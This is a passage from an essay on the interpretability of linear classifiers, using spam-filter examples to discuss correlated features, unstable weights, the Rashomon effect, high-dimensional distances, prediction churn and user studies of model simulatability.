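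A harder objection is that any remedy based on data alone must fail in some cases. Martin and Haufe (2026) illustrate this in *cc-Shapley* with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The patient's blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random variation. A reading of 125 suggests diabetes if the patient ate nothing, but 100 grams of carbohydrate would explain the same reading without it. For a given glucose reading, a good diagnostic model therefore lowers the probability of diabetes as carbohydrate intake rises, and standard attribution gives carbohydrates a negative value, as if a large breakfast protected against the disease.

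People aren't misled by this because they know that breakfast raises glucose, which the model can't learn from the measurements alone. Looking at one feature at a time, as the covariance correction in effect does, would correctly give carbohydrates zero, but it can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose an email is spam exactly when it contains only one of two words, and each word occurs independently in half of all emails. Neither word alone then helps predict whether an email is spam. (A linear filter couldn't learn this rule either, so the objection has more force for other kinds of model.) Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values, the game-theoretical quantity behind SHAP, that uses a diagram of what causes what, and it gives carbohydrates zero. Drawing such a diagram is feasible for a blood test but probably not for 1,899 word stems.

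### Weights that swing from sample to sample

The examples so far have assumed that the program finds the best weights. With a limited number of training examples it can only estimate them, and correlated features make the estimates unreliable. Sharma and colleagues measured this unreliability using data on 21,263 superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance below a certain critical temperature. They predicted this temperature from 81 features. One is the number of chemical elements in the material, and the other 80 are ten summaries, such as the mean, geometric mean and range, of each of eight properties of those elements. Many of these features nearly duplicate one another.

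They drew 500 random samples of 810 materials each, ten materials per feature, and fitted a weighted sum to each sample by ordinary least squares. The predictions were good, but the weights varied so much between samples that their standard deviations were often at least as large as their averages. Researchers normally have only one sample, so two researchers with different samples could have reported quite different weights.

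A standard formula separates two reasons for this. If the features are on a common scale, the variance of a weight is at least roughly

(variance of the target that the features leave unexplained / number of examples) × 1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of this feature's variance that the other features can predict. If they predict none of it, the last factor is 1. If they predict 90%, it is 10, which is the usual warning level. For one feature, the weighted mean of the atomic radius, Sharma and colleagues found a factor of about 10,000. Estimating its weight as precisely as that of an unrelated feature would take about 10,000 times as many materials. Yet this feature had one of the largest weights in the model.

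With 200 materials per feature, the weights varied considerably less between samples, and the model explained about 74% of the variance in both the training data and new data. But the average weights hardly changed, and features with nearly the same meaning still had weights of opposite signs. For instance, the mean atomic mass and the geometric mean of the atomic mass are strongly correlated, and both relate to the critical temperature in the same direction, but one had a positive weight and the other a negative one.

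A calculation with two features shows where the opposite signs come from. Suppose the features have a correlation of 0.98 with each other, and correlations of 0.50 and 0.48 with the target. With all three quantities on a common scale, least squares gives

sum of the weights = (0.50 + 0.48) / (1 + 0.98) = 0.495

difference of the weights = (0.50 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.98) = 1.0

and hence weights of 0.75 and −0.25. The sum is well determined, because its divisor is close to 2. The difference has a divisor of only 0.02, which magnifies a trivial gap between the two features fifty times. If another sample gave correlations of 0.48 and 0.50, the weights would swap to −0.25 and 0.75. The predictions would barely notice, because the two features are almost always equal and only the sum of their weights matters much. It is the case of "dollar" and "dollars" again, with just enough difference between the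 words for the program to pick a split and too little for the split to mean anything.

Ridge regression is least squares with a squared penalty. In this calculation, it adds the strength of the penalty to both divisors, which hardly affects the sum but greatly reduces the difference.

| Strength of the penalty | First weight | Second weight | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 25.3% |
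| 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.09 | 25.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 24.5% |

Sharma and colleagues saw the same on the superconductors. A penalty of 0.1 kept the predictions good, made the weights much steadier and removed most of the alternation in sign, but it could not identify one set of weights as the right one. As in the table, the weights can change a lot with the strength of the penalty while the accuracy stays nearly the same, so accuracy is a poor guide to which strength gives weights worth interpreting. Under a very strong penalty, the weights shrink towards zero and become proportional to each feature's own correlation with the target. At a typical setting, a ridge regression weight therefore mixes a feature's role given all the others with its link to the target by itself, and strengthening the penalty gradually shifts the mixture towards the latter.

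It is unclear how far this applies to spam filters. Word features are mostly zero, and after stemming few pairs of words have a correlation near 0.98. But weights can still swing when a word is predictable from many other words together, and the course filter had about two training emails per feature, compared with ten materials per feature in the superconductor samples. The filter's squared penalty would dampen the swings. Burrell's weights closely match those in gtraskas's rerun, but both came from the same 4,000 emails, so the match doesn't show whether the weights would be similar with different emails. A fair test would be to train the filter on several separate collections of mail and compare the weights.

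### Equally accurate filters with different weights

Breiman (2001) called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. His example was choosing the best five of 30 features for a linear model. There are 142,506 ways to choose five, and many of the resulting equations may have errors within 1% of the lowest. These equations contain different features with different weights, and each suggests a different explanation of what drives the outcome. The course filter has 1,899 stems, so there are about 200 trillion ways to choose five.

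Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that, because of the effect, people who fit models to learn how their data arose could not determine which model generated the data. A support vector machine has a single best solution, as the rerun of the course exercise illustrated. But that solution is best by only a small margin and under one particular penalty, which is weak evidence that its weights describe spam better than those of solutions that do almost as well. The same problem arose in the two training runs of Burrell's digit network, a model that has no single best solution.

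Models that agree on the training data can also disagree later, which Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*. If a newsletter contains "dollars" but not "dollar", the three pairs of weights for "dollar" and "dollars" change its score differently. The pair (0.4, 0.4) adds 0.4, (0.8, 0) adds nothing, and (1.3, −0.5) subtracts 0.5. If the email is close to the threshold, one filter would send it to the inbox and another to the spam folder. Testing the filters on more mail from the original collection would not have revealed any difference, because the two words always occur together there.

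Lin and colleagues also recall an older finding that, when data are scarce, a rule that gives every feature the same weight can predict better than one with fitted weights, because the errors in estimating the weights exceed the real differences between the features. In that case, a ranking of words by fitted weight would mostly reflect estimation errors.

### What a weight does describe

A weight of −1 on length still describes exactly what the filter does. If a sender adds a paragraph without money words, the score falls by 1, whatever the correlations in the training mail. A sender who wants to get a letter past the filter needs this number, and the corrected value of zero would mislead them. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction. In its example with a suppressor, both features influence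 the model's decision, but only one is statistically related to the class.

The defence is sound, and the mistake is to treat a weight as a fact about spam. But the condition that "everything else stays the same" is hard to meet. If the sender adds an ordinary paragraph, which contains one money word, the score goes up by 1 and down by 1, so it doesn't change. Across the four emails, the score doesn't depend on length, even though length has a weight. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use a similar example to question what people mean when they say a model "uses" a feature.

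People also tend to want weights for purposes other than editing an email. Wilming, Budding and colleagues imagine a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a blood marker for it whose normal level differs by sex. A good diagnostic model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets a weight. A clinician who sees that weight may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease. Simplifying the model would not prevent this mistake, because even a sparse model may need to include sex to predict well.

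Haufe, Wilming and colleagues make the same point about legally protected attributes such as sex and race: a model may give such an attribute a weight to remove its influence from other features. The weight on "Nigeria" could do this too. "Dollar" and "please" together add 0.58 to an email's score. If legitimate letters that mention Nigeria contain both words more often than other legitimate letters do, the filter will block too many of them, and a weight of −0.58 on "Nigeria" would offset what the two words add. An auditor reading the weights would see special leniency towards one country, but deleting the weight to treat countries equally would block more legitimate letters. A filter could also learn −0.58 because most of the training emails that mentioned Nigeria happened to be legitimate. The auditor would have to examine the training emails to find out which had occurred, because the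 weight would be the same in both cases.

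## What changes when features are added

Engineers keep adding features to a spam filter, such as new words, facts about the sender or the number of links. Burrell wrote that a classifier becomes harder to reason about, debug or improve as its features multiply. She cited Domingos, who had warned practitioners that "intuition fails in high dimensions".

In Domingos's article, this warning heads a section on geometry and on generalising from a limited number of examples. His slides, *Twelve Key Ideas In Machine Learning*, list the same points under the same heading, and neither text mentions debugging there. Domingos comes closest in the article, where he writes that people can find the boundary between two classes by eye in two or three dimensions, but that in high dimensions "it's hard to understand what is happening". Burrell's claim about debugging therefore needs separate evidence of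 how adding a feature affects a classifier's weights and outputs.

### Distances between emails

Domingos points out that with only 100 yes-or-no features, a trillion training examples cover about 10^−18 of the possible inputs. Each additional feature halves that share.

High-dimensional shapes are also unfamiliar. Nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, which Domingos compares to an orange that is nearly all skin. In d dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by 0.99^d, so the outer 1% of the radius holds 1 − 0.99^d of the volume. That share is 3% in three dimensions and 63% in 100. In 1,899 dimensions, the size of the course filter's dictionary, it is all but about five billionths.

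Adding features also has strange effects on the distances between points. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) treats these separately from the effect on where the volume lies. Domingos illustrates them with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the label of the most similar training example. Suppose an email belongs to a class only if two particular yes-or-no features are both 1, and the distance between two emails is the number of features on which they differ. The problem is easy when those are the only two features.

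If we add 98 irrelevant features, each of which is 1 in a random half of all emails, two emails will differ on about 49 of them by chance, with a standard deviation of √(98/4) ≈ 4.95. The two relevant features can add at most 2 to the distance, so a training email that matches the new one on both is closer than one that matches on neither only about 61% of the time, counting ties as half. Domingos concludes that the classifier's predictions are effectively random.

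Removing the irrelevant features would not always help. If the examples lie on a regular grid, a point in d dimensions has 2d nearest neighbours, all equally far away, so distance gives no reason to prefer one over another. There are four such neighbours in two dimensions and 3,798 in 1,899 dimensions.

Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, use a general test from 1999 for this problem. The test is whether the variance of the distance between points, divided by the square of its mean, falls to zero as the number of dimensions grows. If it does, the farthest point ends up hardly farther away than the nearest. For d independent binary features that each equal 1 half the time, the variance is d/4 and the squared mean is d²/4, so the ratio is 1/d, which falls to zero.

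A spam filter can justify blocking an email by showing the most similar spam from its training set, but this kind of explanation is less reliable when distances are nearly equal. A little noise is then likely to change which point is nearest, according to *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025). The same paper describes "hubs", points slightly closer to the average of the data than most. A hub can be the nearest neighbour of many other points while being far from all of them. A filter with this problem might show the same advert to justify blocking dozens of unrelated emails.

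A weighted sum doesn't measure distances between emails, so none of this harms it directly. In Domingos's example, a linear classifier with weights of 1 on the two relevant features, zero on the other 98 and a threshold of 1.5 gets every email right. But those zeros are hard to learn from limited data. Suppose training leaves each of the 98 weights off by about 0.05 in a random direction, and the threshold corrects for their average effect. The errors then shift a typical email's score by about 0.25, against a margin of 0.5, and the classifier gets about 2% of emails wrong. With 1,897 irrelevant features and the same error in each weight, the typical shift is 1.1 and the classifier gets about a quarter of emails wrong.

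Training on more emails and penalizing large weights both reduce such errors. Testing on new emails would also reveal them, so they are easier to notice than a misleading explanation.

### Real data have fewer effective dimensions

*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) found that distances converged in the same way for data from four types of distribution, and concluded that the effect is intrinsic to high-dimensional geometry. That conclusion is too strong if features are correlated, because correlations help to keep distances meaningful, although they also make weights hard to read. In the extreme case where all d features are copies of one yes-or-no feature, two emails differ either on every feature or on none, and the ratio of the distance's variance to its squared mean is 1, however large d is.

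Nearest-neighbour classifiers recognise handwritten digits quite well, even though every pixel is a dimension, because images of digits make up a tiny part of all possible images. Domingos calls this concentration of data the "blessing of non-uniformity".

Researchers have since measured how few dimensions text representations effectively use. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a word or a text, and its intrinsic dimension is roughly how many numbers are needed to capture its structure. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) estimated intrinsic dimensions of about 10 to 30 for widely used word embeddings of 300 numbers. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, estimated between 11 and 81 for several models that represent whole texts, some with 4,096 numbers.

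Tsukagoshi and Sasano also truncated the embeddings and trained a logistic regression on what remained. Two of the models classified almost as well with only the first eight dimensions as with all of them. One of these scored 76.3 with two dimensions, slightly more than an older model with all 1,024. The older model got steadily worse as dimensions were removed, and searching for matching documents took more dimensions than classification did. The amount of redundancy therefore depends on the model and the task.

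A low intrinsic dimension makes similarity more reliable, but it doesn't give a reader eight understandable features in place of 4,096, because each of the eight is a mixture that the network learned and has no name.

Unlike embeddings, bags of words have features that are nearly all zero. Two emails with 45 stems each, like the course's sample email, would share about one stem if the stems were picked at random (45 × 45 / 1,899 = 1.07), and would differ on about 88 features. Two versions of the same scam letter that share 40 of their 45 stems would differ on only 10. Real emails share more words than random ones do, but near-copies should still stand out. A filter could reasonably show someone an earlier version of the scam letter they received, but the email it picks as "most similar" to an ordinary note might mean very little.

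Lakshman and colleagues proved that searches among lists of mostly zeros stay stable under certain conditions, one of which is that a few of the non-zero entries account for most of the total. A plain yes-or-no bag of words doesn't meet this condition because every word that occurs counts equally, but a version that gives rare words higher values might.

### How a new feature moves the old weights

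The evidence for Burrell's claim is better when it comes to the weights. Suppose a program fits a score by ordinary least squares with "click" as its only feature and arrives at a weight of 0.5. An engineer adds "unsubscribe" and refits the score to the same emails. The weights then obey an exact rule:

old weight of "click" = new weight of "click" + weight of "unsubscribe" × slope

The slope is how much more often "unsubscribe" occurs in emails with "click" than in emails without it. If the shares are 60% and 10%, the slope is 0.5. With a weight of 0.6 for "unsubscribe", the rule gives

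0.5 = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5

so the weight of "click" falls from 0.5 to 0.2, although the emails are the same as before. The old weight included part of the effect of "unsubscribe", because the two words often occur together. The constant also falls, by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

| Words in the email | Contributions before | Contributions after | Change in score, including the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | −0.06 |
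| "click" only | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.36 |
| "unsubscribe" only | 0 | 0.6 | +0.54 |
| both | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.24 |

Every email's score changes, even if the email contains neither word. But the average score of emails with "click" stays the same, because 40% of them lose 0.36 and 60% gain 0.24. An engineer who monitored only that average would miss these changes.

When a model has many features, adding another changes each old feature's weight by the new feature's weight times the old feature's slope in a regression of the new feature on all the old ones. These changes can be tiny and still matter together. Suppose the new feature records whether the sender used a bulk-mailing service and has a weight of 0.6, and 45 newsletter words each raise the predicted chance that the sender used one by two percentage points. Each word's weight falls by 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012, which nobody comparing the two lists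 of weights would investigate. But the score of an email that contains all 45 words and did not come through a bulk-mailing service falls by 0.54, more than the weight of any single word in Burrell's filter. If its old score was 0.4 above the threshold, the email now reaches the inbox.

The rule is exact only for ordinary least squares. Adding a feature to logistic regression or a support vector machine also changes the old weights, but not by such a simple formula. With naive Bayes, an engineer can add "unsubscribe" without changing any other weight, but the method still double counts evidence from correlated words.

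### Features in systems that people maintain

Adding or removing a feature may change the weights of all the others when the model is retrained, and so may a change in the pattern of one feature's values. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, engineers at Google, calls this "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and extends the principle to training settings and the selection of data. The paper draws on experience with working systems and doesn't measure how often such changes cause faults.

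"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes how systems accumulate features that contribute little. A feature may become redundant when a better one is added, without anyone noticing. Under deadline pressure, a team may add a whole group of features because the group helped, even though some of them did nothing. Researchers are tempted to keep a feature for a very small gain in accuracy. When two features are correlated, training may favour the one that isn't the cause, and the system may then predict badly if the correlation later breaks.

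In one example, a company changes its product numbers and keeps both the old and the new numbers as features. The model still relies on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that supplies the old numbers, and predictions for those products become less accurate. The fault is hard to trace because the deleted code was not part of the model.

Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly leaving out one feature at a time, retraining, and removing features whose absence makes no difference. Correlated features can mislead this test. If "dollar" and "dollars" always occur together, leaving out either one makes no difference, so both appear useless, but deleting both would lose everything they contributed. An engineer should therefore delete one feature, retrain, and test again before deleting the next. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) points out that such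 tests are appropriate for choosing features but can give almost no importance to a feature that carries substantial information through its correlations.

Newer importance scores can have the same property by design. *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) scores each feature by the information it adds beyond its most closely related neighbours, so exact duplicates all score zero. The method had its clearest advantage on artificial data with added near-duplicates, and its results on real data were mixed. An engineer deciding whether to delete "dollar" could learn from a score of zero that the word is replaceable, but that score would be a poor answer to someone asking why an email about dollars went to the spam folder.

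### Verdicts that change after an update

Adding features matters to users when it changes verdicts. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard et al., 2016) defines churn as the percentage of inputs whose verdict changes when a new version of a classifier replaces the old one. Suppose the old version is 90% accurate and the new one 91%. At best, the new version corrects 1% of the verdicts and changes no others, so churn is 1%. At worst, it corrects all of the old version's mistakes (10% of inputs) and makes new mistakes on another 9%, so churn is 19%.

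Churn makes it harder to tell whether an update is an improvement. In the best case, every changed verdict is a correction, and labelling ten is enough to show that the update helped. In the worst case, only ten in nineteen changes are corrections, and an engineer would have to label almost 1,000 to be confident of the improvement. Small updates may change too few verdicts to test easily. If modifying a feature changes the verdict on 0.1% of emails, a test set of 10,000 contains only ten changed verdicts, and at least nine must be corrections to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

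Cormier and colleagues also measured churn on three public datasets while adding three to seven features and some training examples. On one dataset about the popularity of news articles, they went from 58 features to 61 and from 8,000 training examples to 10,000. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, rose from 64.5% to 65.1%. The update corrected about 107 mistakes for every 100 it introduced. It therefore changed roughly 18% of all verdicts to gain 0.6 percentage points. An engineer who labelled 100 of the changed verdicts would have had an 8.5% chance of confirming the improvement.

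This supports Burrell's point that classifiers are hard to improve, but it doesn't show that the added features were responsible, because the training examples also changed. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that retraining on a random resample of the same chemistry data changed some predictions without new features. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) connects churn to the Rashomon effect, since an update may replace one good model with another.

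To find out what a new feature does, an engineer should first retrain the old version on resampled emails a few times and count the verdicts that change. Only churn (changed verdicts) beyond that level is evidence against the feature. Training can also reduce churn. Cormier and colleagues reduced it in all nine of their comparisons, typically by about 20% and with little effect on accuracy, by training new versions partly to reproduce the old version's outputs where those had been correct.

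### Rankings in small and large datasets

Recent data on explanations seem at first to support Burrell strongly. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) surveyed 77 public datasets. For each one, they trained 20 models, all sums of small decision trees, that differed only in their random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. They then ranked each model's features by average SHAP value. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of correlated features, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the rest about which feature was more important. Of the datasets with fewer than 20 features, 35% were unstable, compared with 93% of those with 20 or more.

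Much of this difference could arise because datasets with more features have many more pairs, and one unstable pair is enough to make a dataset unstable. If every pair had an independent 1% chance of being unstable, a dataset with 10 features (45 pairs) would be unstable 36% of the time and one with 20 features (190 pairs) 85% of the time, even though individual pairs would be equally reliable in both.

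The share of unstable pairs is more informative, and Caraker and colleagues report it for eleven datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Unstable pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 8 | 1 of 28 | 4% |
| Diabetes | 10 | 15 of 45 | 33% |
| Heart disease | 13 | 27 of 78 | 35% |
| Adult income | 14 | 10 of 91 | 11% |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 168 of 435 | 39% |
| Ames housing | 76 | 643 of 2,850 | 23% |
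| Communities and crime | 126 | 2,975 of 7,875 | 38% |

In these seven datasets, the number of unstable pairs rises with the number of features, and someone reading a full ranking of 126 features will come across many of them. The share of pairs that are unstable doesn't clearly rise, though the comparison is rough because the datasets also differ in size. Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. A set of loan records with 22 features had three groups of correlated features but no unstable pairs, because the features in each group clearly differed in importance.

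The model in the survey most similar to a spam filter sorted newsgroup posts using 1,000 words. Only two pairs of words were unstable across 50 trained copies, the worse being "eternal" and "hell". Yet the word with the largest attribution varied between copies in 60% of the posts, and the top three words varied in 91%. The ranking of words over all posts was therefore far more stable than the explanation of a single post, which is the kind of explanation someone gets when they ask why an email was blocked. These models were not weighted sums, so the percentages may not apply to a linear filter.

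### Pairs of words

A linear filter gains one weight for each word added to its dictionary. The number of weights grows much faster if the filter also has to account for combinations of words. To tell "Please send money" from "Please don't send money", an engineer could add a feature that is 1 only when "don't" and "money" both occur. A dictionary of 1,899 words has 1,899 × 1,898 / 2 = 1,802,151 pairs of words, about 450 for every email in the course's training set. Adding one more word would add another 1,899 pairs.

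Explanations of single verdicts also get longer. An email with 45 dictionary words has 990 pairs of words, so the list of contributions grows from 45 lines to as many as 1,035. Deleting "please" used to remove one contribution, and now it removes up to 45. Its effect also depends on which other words are present, so an engineer who learns what "please" does in one email can't assume that it does the same in the next.

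How much this matters depends on how many features are linked. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studied models that add up the outputs of small neural networks, each handling one feature or a small group. In the worst case, the time needed to find a set of features sufficient to settle the verdict grows exponentially with the size of the largest linked group, whatever the total number of features. Features can also be linked indirectly. If the model has a term for "free" and "money" and another for "money" and "transfer", all three words belong to one group. A filter with hundreds of separate three-word groups would be manageable, but one with a term for every pair of words would put all 1,899 words into one group.

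### When the missing feature is the fault

Sometimes a filter is hard to debug because it has too few features. If two emails have identical feature values but different correct labels, no set of weights can classify both correctly. Suppose a swindler copies the wording of a supplier's payment reminder. The two emails have the same bag of words, so the filter must block both or deliver both. If an engineer lowers the weight of "payment" enough to deliver the supplier's email, the swindler's email gets through too, and restoring the weight blocks both again.

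A feature for whether the recipient has previously written to the sender's address would separate the two emails, provided that the swindler can't forge the address. Suppose training gives this feature a weight of −3, and the word weights in an email rarely add up to more than 3. Email from people the recipient has written to will then nearly always get through, and the recipient can predict this without knowing any word's weight. Going from 1,899 features to 1,900 has made the filter easier to predict, even though adding the feature also changes the old weights.

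A team that has a classifier for one problem and needs one for a slightly different problem may train a second model to correct the output of the first. Improving the first model can then make the combination worse, because the second has learned to correct mistakes that no longer occur. One remedy Sculley and colleagues recommend is to give the first model features that distinguish the two problems, so that it can learn the corrections itself.

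Domingos likewise calls the choice of features "easily the most important factor" in whether a machine-learning project succeeds. He says learning is easy when many independent features each correlate well with the class. He also warns that extra features can do more harm than good. The two statements are compatible, because features differ in how much new information they add. A near-duplicate of "click" would mostly redistribute weight the filter already had. The record of past correspondence gives the filter information that none of the words provided, and deleting that feature to make the filter smaller would give the supplier and the swindler the same score again.

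## How well people follow models with few and many features

A filter that checks whether the recipient has written to a sender before should be easier to predict than one that relies on words alone. Because this is a claim about people, inspecting the weights can't settle it. Researchers have tested similar claims by asking people to predict a model's output, use the model to make a decision, or repair it.

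### Predicting a model's output

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output for a given input. Researchers measure it by showing people inputs and asking them to predict the model's output. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations of a bird classifier, counted a response as correct when the participant chose the same class as the model, even if the model misclassified the bird.

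Predicting where a filter will send an email is a minimal test of understanding it. Someone who can't do this with the email in front of them can hardly claim to understand the filter, but passing the test is only weak evidence that they do. Anyone can compute the course filter's outputs from its weights without understanding them. A person who had never seen the weights but always recognised spam would also predict nearly all of the outputs, and only the few emails that the filter gets wrong would show that this person didn't understand the filter.

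Experimenters need to separate what people know about the model from what they know about the task. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified the texts without any explanation. This gave a baseline for judging what the explanations added. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used curves that a simulated AI sorted into "Class A" and "Class B", labels that mean nothing outside the experiment.

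### Apartment prices from two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues varied the number of features in the model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side, and most had a linear model to help them.

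Every participant saw eight facts about each apartment, including its bedrooms, bathrooms, area and distance from the subway. One version of the model used only bathrooms and area, and the other used all eight facts. Some participants could see the model's coefficients (the usual name for weights in a price model), while others saw only its predictions. The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

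For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the two-feature model gives a price of $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million. The eight-feature model used the same constant and two coefficients, plus six more coefficients. For the main comparisons, the team chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, so that only the presentation differed.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. Participants who could see the two-feature model's coefficients guessed its predictions most accurately. Those who could see all eight coefficients guessed least accurately, behind even those who saw no coefficients.

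Participants could have done much better by ignoring six of the eight coefficients. The number of bathrooms, the area and the constant were enough to get the right rounded price for the ten ordinary apartments in the test. But nothing indicated that the other six contributions would nearly cancel out, so participants had to attend to all of them or guess which ones mattered.

One of the six extra features was also hard to make sense of. The model gave the total number of rooms a negative coefficient, to account for its correlation with bedrooms and bathrooms, so an extra room appeared to make an apartment cheaper. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that this may have confused people. The eight-feature model therefore differed from the two-feature model in having a strange coefficient as well as more features.

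Being able to predict the model's output did not make people rely on it more. Participants who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients followed the model no more closely than participants who saw the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden. The team designed the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had adopted the model's price.

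The third experiment measured reliance in another way. Participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard of any model, then revised their prices after seeing its predictions. The measure was

weight of advice = |final price − first price| / |model's price − first price|

Someone who raises their estimate from $800,000 to $900,000 after the model predicts $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, weight of advice did not differ significantly between the open two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model. Labelling the predictions as a human expert's rather than a model's also made no difference.

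### Failing to correct a gross error

Showing people a model's coefficients might help them notice its mistakes. To test this, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model predicts a price of $1,516,000, of which $1,050,000 is for bathrooms. It cannot account for how little a third bathroom adds to the value of a one-bedroom apartment.

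Participants who could see the coefficients lowered this price less than those who could not. The table shows how consistent the result was across the four experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people who saw coefficients correct the invented apartment's price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, close to the US median | Yes |
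| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own prices before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's output; half the people saw a warning | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

The warning in the fourth experiment, printed in red, told people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take this into account. It appeared on the invented apartment and on another with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet. People who saw it moved further from the model's inflated prices, and the difference between open and hidden models essentially disappeared. (For the smaller apartment, the data leave room for a modest remaining difference.)

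Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute these results to information overload, in which people busy with the coefficients fail to notice that the apartment is odd. They also considered anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it. In the first two experiments, people set their final price with their guess of the model's output still on the screen. Those who could see the two-feature model's coefficients guessed its output well, and because that output was too high, so was the guess they saw. But the fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and the harm persisted, so this kind of anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

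The overload explanation also has a weakness, because the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, which showed people just two coefficients and a constant. Perhaps seeing that each bathroom adds $350,000 gave people a reason to accept a high price. The warning would have helped in that case too, since it told them to reconsider. The experiment shows that people can see how a model works and still accept a gross error, but it doesn't establish that the amount of information was the cause.

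Overload more naturally explains the results with eight visible coefficients. In both of the first two experiments, participants who saw them were the worst at guessing the model's output, departed furthest from its predictions on ordinary apartments, and gave the least accurate prices. The team found this pattern after the fact and had not registered it as a hypothesis.

Visible coefficients did help the researchers themselves. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the coefficients that the model added a large amount to the price for each bathroom, whatever else the apartment had. Someone who is looking for a model's mistakes, and has time to find them, uses coefficients differently from someone pricing twelve apartments for a flat fee of $2.50.

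### From eight features to thousands

These experiments tested lay people on apartments in one city, using models with at most eight features. In a spam filter with 1,899 features, an email may contain 45 dictionary words, so its sum is far longer than any in the experiments. But each feature is 0 or 1, so the reader doesn't have to multiply, and they only have to predict which side of the threshold the score falls on. It would be surprising if people found the longer sum easier, but how quickly their performance declines between eight features and thousands is unknown.

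The second experiment was a close replication of the first by the same team. Later work has also varied the number of features, though not always with people. *CoAX* (2026) varied it from one to nine, using 100 simulated participants per condition whose reasoning followed a cognitive model fitted to earlier studies. Such a simulation can suggest hypotheses about people, but it can't replicate an experiment on them.

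In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants predicted an AI's output 40 times with the help of rules or weights, and the study varied the complexity of the task and the dataset. The explanations matched the AI on only 90% of the examples, so even a participant who applied one perfectly would mispredict the AI one time in ten. The apartment model's coefficients were the model itself, so applying them perfectly would always give its output.

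In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people worked with a program that searches for good settings by trial, and rated how demanding they found the task. Explanations did not raise the overall load, whatever their format, and mental demand fell slightly. With rule-based explanations, it fell from 64.1 to 59.4 on a 100-point scale. Practice may account for some of the drop, since the same people also rated a baseline phase without explanations. The result seems to count against overload, but people who miss an odd apartment may not feel overworked, and the apartment experiments measured only what people overlooked, not how hard the task felt.

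### Predicting and editing a bag-of-words classifier

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested simulatability on a model much closer to a spam filter. The model was a logistic regression with one feature per word, trained to separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are about 60% accurate at this task and the model is 87.8% accurate, so participants couldn't predict the model's output well just by judging the reviews themselves.

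Each participant guessed the model's prediction for 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. After each training guess, one group saw the review's words highlighted according to their coefficients. They then had up to three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and could watch the confidence change as they typed. A control group did the same without highlights. Neither group saw highlights on the test reviews.

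| | Without coefficients | With coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts guessed correctly | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Verdicts reversed by editing, training reviews | 8.2% | 36.7% |
| Verdicts reversed by editing, test reviews | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Average fall in confidence, test reviews | 5.9 points | 8.9 points |

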